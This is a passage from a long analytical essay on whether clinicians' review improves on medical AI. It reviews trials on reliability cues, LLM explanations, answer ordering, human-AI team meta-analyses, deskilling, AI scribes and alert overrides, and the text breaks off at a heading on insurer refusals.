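*Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea with 272 American adults recruited online, who were not clinicians. They predicted whether a person earned more than $80,000 a year from a table of facts such as age and type of employer. One group worked alone. The other four saw predictions from a model that was right in 32 of 40 cases, and each of these groups received different information about the model's reliability. To calculate accuracy on similar cases, the researchers trained a second, simpler model to group cases according to where the first model tended to go wrong.

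| What participants saw | Average share of correct answers |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| The prediction alone | 79.0% |
| The prediction, after learning that the model was 80% accurate | 79.6% |
| The prediction and the model's confidence in it | 82.5% |
| The prediction and the model's accuracy on similar people | 81.5% |

Only the last two groups did significantly better than people without AI. If physicians respond the same way, the general benchmark figure in Qazi's trial probably contributed little, and most of the effect came from the traffic light.

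Behzad and colleagues also tested misleading warnings. They chose the eight wrong predictions so that the confidence or similar-case figure was low for half of them, a fair warning, and high for the other half. Participants shown either figure followed wrong predictions less often when it was low, and more often when it was high, than participants who saw the prediction alone. A falsely reassuring traffic light could presumably affect a doctor in the same way.

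Gurney, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Confidence Scores*, use the results from these 272 people to recommend similar-case figures for physicians, calling them "especially valuable when the AI was wrong but confident". The original analysis gives this claim little support. In those cases, people who saw similar-case figures followed the wrong advice more often than people who saw no reliability figure. They followed it slightly less often than people who saw the model's confidence, but that difference was not statistically significant.

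In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023), 225 people across three kinds of task received descriptions of how a model performed on particular subgroups. The descriptions helped them correct the model's failures and rely on it where it was more accurate.

Medicine would be a harder setting. Behzad's participants learned after every answer whether they had been right, so they could find out how reliable the figures were. A doctor in an emergency department may never hear how a patient fared. A hospital would also need many past patients with confirmed diagnoses in each group, and it may have only a few for a rare disease, where a warning might be most useful.

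### Explanations that help checking and explanations that persuade

An explanation can help a doctor catch an error if she can check part of it against independent evidence. If an LLM recommends urgent treatment because the patient's potassium is 6.8, she can look up the blood test. If it describes an X-ray as "consistent with pneumonia", she has little to check, because X-rays of several other diseases would also fit that description. Such an explanation may make her more confident in the answer without giving her a better reason to believe it.

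Early explanations of image software were usually visual. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested such explanations on hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The clinicians judged whether patients with acute respiratory failure had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. *The Hospitalist* reports that 226 of them saw the AI's predictions with explanations and 231 saw the predictions alone.

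Accurate predictions with explanations raised diagnostic accuracy by 4.4 percentage points over the clinicians' baseline. Predictions from deliberately biased models lowered it by 11.3 points, and adding explanations did not prevent the drop. A highlighted area on an image shows which part influenced the output, but not why the software treated it as a sign of pneumonia.

LLMs can explain their advice in words, and the format of the explanation may matter. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), 101 US radiologists diagnosed the same 20 patients from a short history and one or more scans. A control group worked without an LLM. The others received advice from GPT-4 in one of three formats: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with a short comment on each,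 or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The researchers left GPT-4's own mistakes in the advice and added no others.

| Format of the advice | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over the control group | Wrong advice followed | Right advice followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 75% | 5.0 points | 25–31% | 81–90% |
| List of five | 65% (first on the list) | 2.5 points | 63–80% | 75–88% |
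| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% | 91–94% |

The ranges cover both cases in which the explanation was right and cases in which it was wrong. Only the gain from step-by-step reasoning was statistically significant. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists spot GPT-4's errors. The comparison with the list makes this plausible, since radiologists followed a wrong first entry far more often than a wrong answer given with step-by-step reasoning. A list of five options may look complete and discourage a doctor from thinking of a sixth. But the list's first entry was wrong in seven of the 20 cases, compared with four for the step-by-step format, so the two groups did not face the same errors.

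The comparison between step-by-step reasoning and a single diagnosis supports their conclusion less, because radiologists followed wrong advice about as often in both formats. Step-by-step reasoning had an advantage partly because GPT-4 diagnosed one more of the 20 patients correctly when it had to reason in steps. Radiologists were also somewhat more willing to follow correct advice in that format.

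When the researchers compared only cases in which GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in every format, the advantage of step-by-step reasoning was no longer significant. They argue that this comparison excludes the cases where the advice made the most difference. Another analysis, which adjusted for correctness, still favoured step-by-step reasoning. The reasoning seems to have made good advice more useful without making bad advice more persuasive, but there is little sign that it helped radiologists catch more errors.

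Explanations made bad AI advice much more persuasive to people without medical training. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026) reports two experiments. In one, 623 members of the public judged whether photographs showed melanoma or a harmless mole. Each person saw 12 photographs, and the AI was wrong about two of them. Some people saw only the AI's prediction and confidence, while others also saw a heat map, similar images or an explanation written by an LLM.

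When the AI was right, its prediction raised accuracy by 13.4 percentage points with the LLM's explanation and 8.6 without it. When the AI was wrong, accuracy fell by 21.1 points with the explanation and 14.6 without it. The LLM's task was to explain another model's predictions, so it gave reasons for each one, right or wrong. For one harmless but irregular mole that the AI had classed as melanoma, it wrote that one half did not match the other, which was a fair description of the mole and is a real warning sign of melanoma.

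In the other experiment, 153 primary care doctors diagnosed various skin conditions from photographs. Wrong AI predictions barely changed their accuracy, whichever explanation came with them. In *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Zewe (2026) reports Xu's view that the difference arises because clinicians already have a diagnosis in mind and check the AI against it, while non-experts use the AI's explanation to form their initial opinion. Medical students who did the same task relied on the AI more than the doctors did, which supports this view.

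The doctors may have been less resistant to the AI's errors than their scores suggest. Without AI, their first-choice diagnosis was correct in only 11.5% of cases, so they had little accuracy to lose. Each doctor saw about 2.5 wrong predictions. If those cases were of average difficulty, ten doctors together would have had only about three correct diagnoses to lose by following the AI. A doctor who switched from one wrong diagnosis to the AI's wrong diagnosis would not have changed the score.

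Explanations did not clearly make these doctors more accurate either. Their accuracy rose by 25.8 points with the prediction alone and by 17.7 points with the LLM's explanation, but the difference between these gains was not statistically significant. The explanations did make the doctors' confidence match their accuracy more closely. That could be useful, since a doctor who feels unsure is more likely to ask a colleague.

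### Forming a judgement before seeing the advice

If clinicians use explanations best when they already have a diagnosis in mind, a hospital could require them to record one before the software shows its own. Xu and colleagues compared this order with showing the AI's diagnosis first and found no significant difference in final accuracy for either the public or doctors. But seeing the AI's diagnosis first made more people deferential, which the researchers defined as getting a case right only when the AI was right. Among doctors who received LLM explanations, the share who were deferential was 19 percentage points higher when they saw the AI's diagnosis first.

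In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) tested the order of AI and physician analysis with 70 US physicians, nearly all in internal medicine. The physicians had an hour to work through up to six vignettes with a version of GPT-4 instructed to act as a collaborator. One group saw the AI's analysis before giving their own. The other group answered first, using ordinary reference sources, then pasted their answers into the system and could revise them. The system also produced a summary of where the physician and the AI agreed and disagreed, with criticisms of each diagnosis.

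Physicians scored 85% when the AI went first and 82% when the physicians did. The difference was not statistically significant, but the trial was only large enough to detect a gap of about ten points or more. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts of the answer most likely to affect a patient, the group that saw the AI first scored 8.9 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16). Both groups beat the 75% that physicians scored before consulting the AI. The AI alone scored about 90%, so a human check may not improve on the software.

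These results favour showing the AI's answer early, but only for software that is usually right. Everett and colleagues planted no errors in the AI's advice and did not report separate scores for good and bad advice. Suppose that seeing the advice first raises a doctor's accuracy by three points when the advice is right and lowers it by 12 when the advice is wrong. Showing it first would then help on balance only if fewer than 20% of the answers were wrong. When physicians answered first and then consulted the AI, their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps fell in 12 cases, about 8% of the total, and rose in 52.

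Having the physician answer first also affected the AI. Everett and colleagues examined 58 cases. The AI's list included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses in 3% of cases when the AI had worked without the physician's answer, and in 48% when the physician had pasted it in, even though the researchers had told the model to disregard that answer when forming its own. A doctor might take the agreement as independent confirmation when it partly results from the doctor's own answer. A hospital could avoid this by running the AI on the patient's record alone and hiding the result until the doctor has answered.

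Making people answer first is one form of cognitive forcing, which means designing software so that users have to think before accepting its advice. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) compared three forms: answering before seeing the AI's suggestion, waiting for the suggestion to appear, and having to request it. The 199 participants were members of the public, not clinicians, and their task was to choose healthier ingredients for meals.

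Cognitive forcing reduced over-reliance compared with showing the AI's suggestion and an explanation, and the benefit was greater for people who enjoy effortful thinking. But participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. A hospital that chooses software by asking staff which version they prefer could therefore pick the one that protects patients least. Spitzer and colleagues similarly found that radiologists rated explanation formats as about equally helpful, even though their accuracy varied with the format.

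### Effects and costs compared

The table shows each remedy's effect and what it would require of a busy clinician. The effects are not directly comparable because the trials used different tasks, participants and comparison groups.

| Remedy | Effect | Cost in time | Where tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark figure and traffic light (Qazi and colleagues) | Scores 7.6 points higher, with sound and flawed advice apparently combined | A figure and a light to read; sessions lasted about 75 minutes | Vignettes, physicians |
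| Accuracy on similar cases (Behzad and colleagues) | Wrong advice followed less often if the figure was low, more often if it was high | One extra figure to read | Income predictions, members of the public |
| Visual explanation (Jabbour and colleagues) | Did not prevent the harm from biased advice | An extra image to inspect | Vignettes, hospital clinicians |
| Step-by-step reasoning (Spitzer and colleagues) | Wrong advice followed about as often as with a single diagnosis; right advice followed slightly more often | About 125 more words to read per case | Vignettes, radiologists |
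| LLM explanation of another model's prediction (Xu and colleagues) | Among the public, larger gains from right advice and larger losses from wrong advice; no clear benefit to doctors' accuracy | A short text to read | Photographs, members of the public and primary care doctors |
| Physician answers first (Everett and colleagues) | No significant difference in overall score; worse final diagnoses and next steps than when the AI went first | About 1 to 1.5 minutes per case | Vignettes, physicians |
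| Cognitive forcing (Buçinca and colleagues) | Less over-reliance than with explanations | An extra step or a wait | Choices about meals, members of the public |

None of these trials took place in live care, where even small delays add up. In Everett's trial, cases took 57 seconds longer on average when physicians answered first, or 92 seconds longer after the researchers excluded participants who had not followed the instructions. For a doctor who sees 20 patients in a shift, that would add 19 to 31 minutes. Under that time pressure, some doctors might type the first diagnosis that comes to mind just to unlock the software's answer.

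Warnings may also lose their effect with repetition. Physicians in Qazi's trial saw six traffic lights, but a hospital doctor might see thousands in a year. Under the registered rules, anything between ChatGPT's usual accuracy and complete certainty would be orange, so orange could become so common that doctors stop noticing it, as many do with drug alerts.

Most of these remedies are also designed for commission errors. A confidence figure or an explanation usually accompanies something the software has reported, so it offers little help when the software marks nothing on a scan. Reading the scan before seeing the software's output could help, because a missing mark cannot influence a judgement the radiologist has already recorded. This would work only if she searches as carefully as she would without the software, and she may not if she knows a second check is coming.

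## Whether a human check improves on the software alone

Most of these trials compared clinicians who had one kind of help with clinicians who had another kind or none. A hospital with accurate software could also act on the software's answer without a human check. Whether a check improves on that depends on how many of the software's errors the reviewer corrects and how many of its right answers she overturns.

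### The condition for a useful check

Let a be the share of cases in which the software is right, c the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects, and f the share of its right answers that she wrongly overturns. After the review, the right answers are those she rightly left alone, a(1 − f), plus the errors she corrected, (1 − a)c:

accuracy after review = a(1 − f) + (1 − a)c

Without review, accuracy is a. Review therefore changes accuracy by (1 − a)c − af, and helps only if (1 − a)c is greater than af.

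Suppose the software is right 95% of the time and a reviewer corrects 40% of its errors. In 1,000 cases the software makes 50 errors and she corrects 20. If she also overturns 3% of the 950 right answers, she adds 28.5 new errors on average, and accuracy falls to 94.15%. If she overturns only 1%, she adds 9.5, and accuracy rises to 96.05%.

The margin shrinks as the software improves. The table keeps c at 40%.

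| Software's accuracy | Errors corrected per 1,000 cases | Share of right answers she can overturn before review does harm |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80 | 10.0% |
| 90% | 40 | 4.4% |
| 95% | 20 | 2.1% |
| 99% | 4 | 0.4% |

Automation bias alone cannot make a reviewed system less accurate than the software. A reviewer who accepts everything corrects none of the software's errors and overturns none of its correct answers, so c and f are both zero, and her check takes time without changing accuracy from a. Only under-reliance, which raises f, can push accuracy below a. Remedies that make clinicians more suspicious may raise f as well as c. If the software is right 95% of the time, each extra percentage point of f lowers accuracy by 0.95 points, while each extra point of c raises it by 0.05. A warning that raises f by one point would therefore have to raise c by 19 points to keep accuracy the same.

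Even a careful reviewer can fail to improve on the software alone. Suppose the software answers a yes-or-no question, such as whether a scan shows a bleed, correctly 95% of the time. A doctor working alone is right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. In 1,000 scans they disagree 140 times, and the software is right in 95 of those. If the doctor overrules it whenever they disagree, accuracy drops to her own 90%. She can improve on the software only if she can tell which disagreements she is likely to be right about, perhaps because she knows about an operation that is missing from the software's data.

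The formula simplifies what reviewers do by treating each case as a choice between accepting an answer and replacing it. Sivaraman and colleagues point out that clinicians may follow only part of a recommendation, depending on how urgent the case is.

### Errors that average accuracy hides

Accuracy gives every error the same weight. The reviewer who overturns 3% of right answers lowers accuracy to 94.15%, but patients are much better off with her if the 20 errors she corrects are torn aortas that the software missed and the 28.5 she adds are unnecessary scans. Her review does more good than harm if the average error she corrects is at least 1.43 times as harmful as the average error she adds (28.5 ÷ 20 ≈ 1.43). The reviewer who raises accuracy to 96.05% might do harm if she mostly cancels needless follow-up appointments and occasionally dismisses a cancer.

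A review can also move errors from one group of patients to another. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 patients are on dialysis, and the software is wrong about 30 of them and about 20 of the other 900. A reviewer who understands dialysis corrects 20 of the 30 errors but adds 20 among the other patients. Accuracy rises from 70% to 90% for dialysis patients and falls from about 98% to 96% for everyone else. Overall accuracy is still 95%, so a hospital that looked only at the average would conclude that she made no difference.

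### Teams compared with their better member

Many studies of human-AI teams only compare people using AI with people working alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) also compared the team with the AI alone. It pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023, using Hedges' g, which expresses a difference in standard deviations so that researchers can combine unlike measures. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

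People and AI together did better than either alone when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54).

Two tasks from one of the pooled studies illustrate the difference. The AI was right 73% of the time at both. People classifying photographs of birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. That is 17 points better than the AI alone, so they must have corrected at least 63% of its errors. People spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone, not much better than guessing, and 69% with the AI. Because that is 4 points worse than the AI alone, they must have overturned at least 5% of its right answers, and more if they also corrected some of its errors. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the software. This is a hypothesis, since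 the experiments did not vary skill separately.

Several features of the evidence may make teams look worse than they would be in a hospital. The participants included crowdworkers and students as well as doctors. Using the better of two noisy scores as the baseline, chosen after the results were in, also slightly overstates it, because the higher score is more likely to have been raised by chance. Participants also had little chance to improve. According to *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), a re-analysis of the same data, only 10 of the 74 papers had conditions in which participants learned whether they had been right, and only three tracked how their use of the AI changed over time.

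Newer AI has not changed the pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and pool experiments with generative AI, and by October 2026 they had covered 420 papers. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 results because most experiments didn't test the AI alone. The team checked the agents' work on just 30 papers at each stage.

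Both analyses suggest dividing the task between people and AI as an alternative to removing the human. In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, a person made the final decision in every case after seeing the AI's input. In the 2026 analysis, teams did better when people and AI handled different parts of the task, although this is a correlation across studies and may reflect other differences between them.

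Dividing the cases between the software and the reviewer could have a similar benefit. Suppose the software can sort 1,000 cases into 800 in which it is 99% accurate and 200 in which it is 79% accurate, which again makes 95% overall. The reviewer who corrects 40% of errors and overturns 3% of right answers lowers accuracy to 94.15% if she checks everything. If she checks only the 200 doubtful cases, she corrects about 17 errors and adds about five, and accuracy rises to 96.2%. However, nobody then checks the other 800 cases, and the eight errors among them could include the most dangerous ones.

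A hospital can also combine diagnoses that physicians and software make separately, so that nobody reviews another's answer. Nikolas Zöller and colleagues combined diagnoses from physicians and five LLMs for 2,133 written cases. The mixed groups were more accurate than physicians or LLMs alone. UCSF CODEX's *Human-AI collaboratives improve DxEx* also reports this result. Physicians evidently know things that the models miss, even if they often fail to add that knowledge when they review a model's answer. But a hospital would need several independent opinions for each patient, which is expensive.

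### Clinicians with and without software

Conventional decision support modestly improves what clinicians do. *Computerised clinical decision support systems and absolute improvements in care* (Kwan, Lo and colleagues, 2020) pooled 108 controlled studies, mostly of reminders and alerts. The systems raised the share of patients who received the recommended care by 5.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval 4.0 to 7.6). In the trials that measured clinical results such as blood-pressure control, the median improvement was only 0.3 percentage points. A hospital can't use these findings to decide whether to remove the clinician, because a clinician still has to act on an alert, for example by giving a missed vaccine.

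There is little randomised evidence on AI that predates LLMs. *Impact of AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems on Diagnostic Accuracy* (2026) pooled five trials, four of them on chest X-rays, and found a standardised gain of 0.18, with a confidence interval that almost reached zero. The gain lost statistical significance when the analysis left out one trial. The published figures are also hard to reconcile. The four X-ray trials average 0.38 and the fifth, with 58 physicians, found 0.02, so this small trial would need more than half the total weight to bring the average down to 0.18.

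LLMs help physicians by about the same amount. Tretow, Schwebel and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of LLM Assistance on Diagnostic Accuracy*, pooled 15 studies with 498 physicians and found g = 0.20. If scores follow a bell curve, that would put the average physician with an LLM ahead of about 58% of physicians without one. Meta-analyses by Guoyong Wang and colleagues (2026) and Mingyang Chen and colleagues (2026) also found that clinicians were more accurate with LLMs on several diagnostic measures. Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026), who summarize both in *AI Consilium*, add that effects varied with the model, the design and the type of case, and that bias in the studies and selective publication remain substantial risks.

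Less experienced clinicians seem to gain most from a model's suggestions. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, suggestions improved the diagnoses of less experienced physicians but not those of specialists, and biased suggestions greatly reduced the gain. In a randomised trial described in MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026), an LLM cleared by European regulators saved physicians time on each case but did not make them more accurate.

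Human review looks less useful when compared with the software alone. In the best-known early comparison, a 2024 trial by Ethan Goh and colleagues, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve the diagnostic reasoning of 50 physicians working through vignettes based on real patients. Bokov and colleagues note that GPT-4 performed strongly by itself, although that result was exploratory and the model is now several generations old.

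Even physicians trained to use LLMs can score lower than the model alone. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports a trial in which 58 trained physicians scored 71.4% with an LLM and 42.6% with conventional resources. The LLM alone scored 11.5 points higher than the physicians who used it. But in *From Tool to Teammate*, the trial by Everett and colleagues, the AI alone did not score significantly higher than physicians who had its help.

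These scores include credit for reasoning and next steps as well as the final diagnosis, so they are not values of a in the formula. They also can't be used to tell whether physicians fell short because they overturned good advice or because they never read it. A 2025 review of 52 clinical studies found that teams of clinicians and AI rarely outperformed both the clinician alone and the AI alone. According to the summary on HIFA's *Human-AI teaming in healthcare*, clinicians gained more when they saw the case and the AI's output together than when they judged the case first, which agrees with Everett's result for final diagnoses.

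### The argument for autonomous AI

In August 2026 the medical journal JAMA published *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, an essay by the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla. They argue that once AI is consistently better than physicians at a task, a physician who checks its work is likely to make the results worse, and they reject the view that AI-aided physicians will provide the best care and AI alone an "economy class" option. They believe AI already rivals or outperforms physicians at taking a history, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing guideline-based treatment and managing chronic disease. They expect it to be ready to work alone in some clinical tasks by 2030.

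*When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (Medical Economics, 2026) cites three comparisons of AI with physicians or ordinary care. OpenAI's o3 model put the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, compared with 15.9% for 20 physicians who reviewed 302 of them. A Microsoft system solved about four times as many of 56 difficult cases as physicians did, though the physicians had no access to colleagues, textbooks or the internet. In a trial with real patients, people with type 2 diabetes who adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI reached the right dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days under ordinary care. Adjusting insulin is a narrow task, and part of the advantage may come from how often software can change a dose between appointments.

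Emanuel and colleagues base their claim about checking on the 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro's team and the review of 52 clinical studies. They blame algorithm aversion, the tendency to override an algorithm even after learning that it is more accurate, and describe it as strongest among highly trained experts. In the formula, this is a high f. The experiments with planted errors found the opposite problem, a low c, often in the same kinds of physician. Both can occur together, because a physician may reject good advice in one case and accept bad advice in the next. The essay's argument depends on how large f is among clinicians who use current models every day, and vignette trials are a poor way to measure that.

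Two of the four authors have a financial interest in the answer. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, an AI health company, and Vinod Khosla has invested in Curai and OpenAI. The four do concede that most of their evidence comes from simulated cases, that LLMs sometimes behave unpredictably under adversarial testing, and that in a few recent studies physicians matched or beat AI.

Many physicians objected. John Whyte, head of the American Medical Association, told Axios (*Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, 2026) that physicians "have to be in the loop" and doubted that people with chest pain would want an LLM to treat them. His doubt is about what patients want, so it would stand even if the LLM were more accurate. The physician Vinay Prasad, by contrast, thought it "absolutely possible" that AI alone would make some decisions better than a doctor with AI.

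The most substantial reply concerns what the studies measure. In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, Ranji draws on decades of attempts to improve hospital care to argue that better scores on a process, such as choosing tests or following guidelines, do not necessarily mean healthier patients. In a randomised trial in Kenyan primary care clinics, an LLM improved how clinicians documented diagnoses and treatment plans but had no effect on how often treatment failed. Kwan similarly found a clear gain in recommended care but very little in clinical results. The Kenyan trial doesn't refute the essay, because it tested clinicians with an LLM, and Emanuel and colleagues could attribute the lack of effect to the clinicians.

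Test cases also leave out some of a doctor's work, because someone has already decided which of the patient's complaints matter and written them down in medical language. Few studies go beyond such material. Chen, Alyakin and colleagues (2026) identified 4,609 clinical studies of LLMs published between January 2022 and September 2025. Of these, 1,048 used data from real patients, and only 19 of those were prospective randomised trials. The supplement to *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026) accepts that LLMs can match or outperform clinicians on selected reasoning tasks, but not that this establishes their safety in real care.

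### Noticing when the software gets worse

The formula treats a as fixed, but software that was accurate last year may not be accurate now. A hospital might replace its scanners, a laboratory might change its units, or a new infection might cause symptoms like those of an old one. The software can then make the same error for every affected patient until somebody notices.

Suppose such a change cuts the software's accuracy from 95% to 85%. The reviewer who corrects 40% of errors and overturns 3% of right answers lowered accuracy by 0.85 percentage points before the change. Now she raises it by 3.45 points, to 88.45%. Over the long run, her check would raise average accuracy if the software spent more than about a fifth of the time in its worse state. A smaller share would be enough if her corrections also alerted the hospital to the fault.

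This is a good argument for having people monitor the software, but a weaker one for having a clinician check every answer. A hospital could ask clinicians to diagnose a random sample of patients without seeing the software's answers, then compare both sets of diagnoses with later test results. This audit might detect a fall in accuracy faster than reviewers who have grown used to agreeing with the software. But a small sample might contain no cases of a rare disease, so a harmful fault in diagnosing it could go unnoticed for months.

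### Loss of skill after routine use

Both the check and the audit need clinicians who can still do the work unaided. Emanuel and colleagues cite skill loss among endoscopists as a reason to expect AI's lead to grow. The main evidence is *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025), a study of four Polish centres that introduced AI to mark polyps on the video during a colonoscopy. Endoscopists then used the AI in some examinations and not in others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

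Before their clinics introduced AI, endoscopists found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies. Afterwards, when working without AI, they found one in 22.4% of 648, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 endoscopists had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so inexperience cannot explain the fall.

Other changes might explain the fall in detection. The study was observational, and the two periods involved different patients. The total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, and busier endoscopists may have searched less carefully. In the later period, they found adenomas in only 25.3% of examinations with AI, a smaller share than they had found without it in the earlier period. If the AI helped at all, something besides lost skill, such as healthier patients or a heavier workload, probably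 lowered detection both with and without it. Three months is also too short to show whether the fall would continue, level off or reverse with practice.

If the loss is real, it would lower c. Suppose a reviewer who corrects 40% of the software's errors loses skill in the same proportion as the endoscopists' detection rate fell, about a fifth, so that she corrects only 32%. With f at 1% and software that is right 95% of the time, accuracy after review falls from 96.05% to about 95.6%, still above the software's 95%. Her review would make accuracy worse than the software alone only if c fell below 19%.

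She might also lose the confidence to overrule the software. Then f would fall along with c, and accuracy would drift towards the software's own 95%. The hospital's figures would look stable even as the check stopped having any effect, and the hospital would find out only when the software failed or a clinician had to work without it. The danger may be greater for trainees who use AI from their first day. They never acquire the skill, so a study comparing clinicians before and after the software arrives would not detect that they lack it.

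## What sign-off amounts to in hospitals and insurance companies

A reviewer who has lost the skill or confidence to correct the software can still sign off on its work. Others take her signature to mean that a competent person has checked the document against the facts, and she is answerable for any errors whether or not she checked. A doctor who signs a discharge letter unread is as responsible for it as one who spent ten minutes checking it, and the two letters look the same in the file.

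Signers also differ in what they can check a draft against. A doctor who signs the note of her own consultation has her memory of it, at least for a few hours. If she is replying to a patient's message, she has the medical record. A physician who signs an insurer's refusal has usually never met the patient. The claim file is the only evidence, so a physician who doesn't open it has nothing to check the refusal against.

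### Drafted messages and notes

Some health systems now use an LLM to draft replies to messages that patients send through an online portal, and the doctor edits and sends them. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes a 2025 simulation in which 20 practising primary care doctors reviewed 18 such drafts. Four contained serious errors. One misspelled a drug name, one gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination and one missed signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth mistook a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, for a stomach bug.

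At least 13 of the 20 doctors missed each error, and 35% to 45% sent each faulty draft unedited, so at least four doctors must have edited each one without correcting the error. Only five noticed the problem with the child, and one doctor corrected all four drafts. Afterwards, 75% of the doctors said the drafts were safe to use. The simulation had no group of doctors writing replies from scratch, so some of these errors might have occurred anyway.

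Clinicians in live practice reject most AI-drafted replies to patients. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) examined the computer logs of 75 health professionals in New York and found that they used 19.4% of the drafts. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that pilots elsewhere also found low use, and that nearly all drafts needed editing. These clinicians are clearly not sending whatever the software writes, but they use the drafts that look good enough, and a draft with a convincing error would be among them.

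AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the clinical note, give the doctor much more to check. In *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), three commercial scribes produced 565 notes from the same 142 recorded or scripted consultations, and 31.3% of the notes contained at least one verified failure. The failures were concentrated in allergies, medication and invented patient details. Two of the scribes also recorded what patients said on the telephone as findings from a physical examination.

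AI models did most of the counting, and the result depends heavily on how strict they were. In a sample of the notes, the share with a failure ranged from 28% to 97%. Two clinicians checked 33 of the findings and upheld 32, so the listed failures are probably real even though the overall rate is uncertain. The notes were also unsigned drafts, so the rate measures how often a signer has a failure to catch, and some of the errors would not have reached a patient's record.

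There is less evidence on what signers do with such notes. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* reports a pilot in which 31 physicians used a scribe for two months in 2024. Among 960 notes with data on editing, physicians changed a median of 9.0% of the words and left 14.9% of the notes untouched. The average share of words changed ranged from 1.9% to 69.3% across physicians. Specialty and writing style must explain some of that spread, but it is wide enough to suggest that a signature means quite different things from one physician to the next.

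Clinicians may also focus their editing on the wrong parts of the note. According to *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, they edit most heavily in the assessment and plan, which covers the diagnosis and what to do about it. Allergies and examination findings, where Fox and colleagues found many of the failures, usually appear elsewhere in the note. The paper also reports that clinicians who face closer scrutiny over billing and legal risk put more effort into editing.

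Human review can remove many errors. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in clinical documentation, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. Transcription mistakes are often easy to see. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* describes a scribe used by Dutch-speaking cardiologists that wrote the stomach drug pantoprazole as "plantenzorg", which means plant care. The scribe also wrote "Advice: continue chemotherapy" after a patient had described a history of cancer. A tired reader is more likely to overlook the second error, because it is a normal sentence about a real part of the patient's history, and omitted facts are even harder to spot.

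Careful editing also uses up the time that the software was meant to save. *For the record* describes a simulation in which clinicians took a mean of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft. At that rate, a doctor who sees 20 patients a day would spend an hour and a half editing.

### Alerts that doctors dismiss

A prescribing alert warns a doctor against an order she has already written. She can usually dismiss the warning and proceed, and most doctors do so often. In a 2006 review of the research, Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts.

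Prescribers who override many alerts may be using good judgement, but a hospital that tracks only the override rate can't tell whether they are. Karen Nanji and colleagues (2014), in *Overrides of Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support Alerts in Outpatients*, found that prescribers overrode 52.6% of about 157,000 alerts. Reviewers judged roughly half of the overrides they examined to be appropriate. Prescribers overrode allergy and kidney-function alerts at almost the same rate, 77% and 78%, but reviewers considered 92% of the allergy overrides appropriate and only 12% of the kidney ones.

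Constant false alarms make under-reliance likely. Suppose a doctor sees 100 alerts a week, three of which would prevent harm. Finding those three takes her 33 minutes if she spends 20 seconds on each alert. If she dismisses every alert immediately, she is right 97 times out of 100, and she may never learn what happened to the other three patients. After a few months, she may dismiss alerts before reading them.

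The doctors in the message simulation faced the reverse pattern, because 14 of their 18 drafts were sound and sending a draft was usually right. People learn the response that suits most cases, which is to accept when the software is usually right and dismiss when it is usually wrong. Adding more warnings to catch more errors may therefore backfire. Removing 80 of the 97 useless alerts would leave the doctor with 20 alerts, three of which matter, and give her more reason to read them.

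### Cigna's batches of refusals

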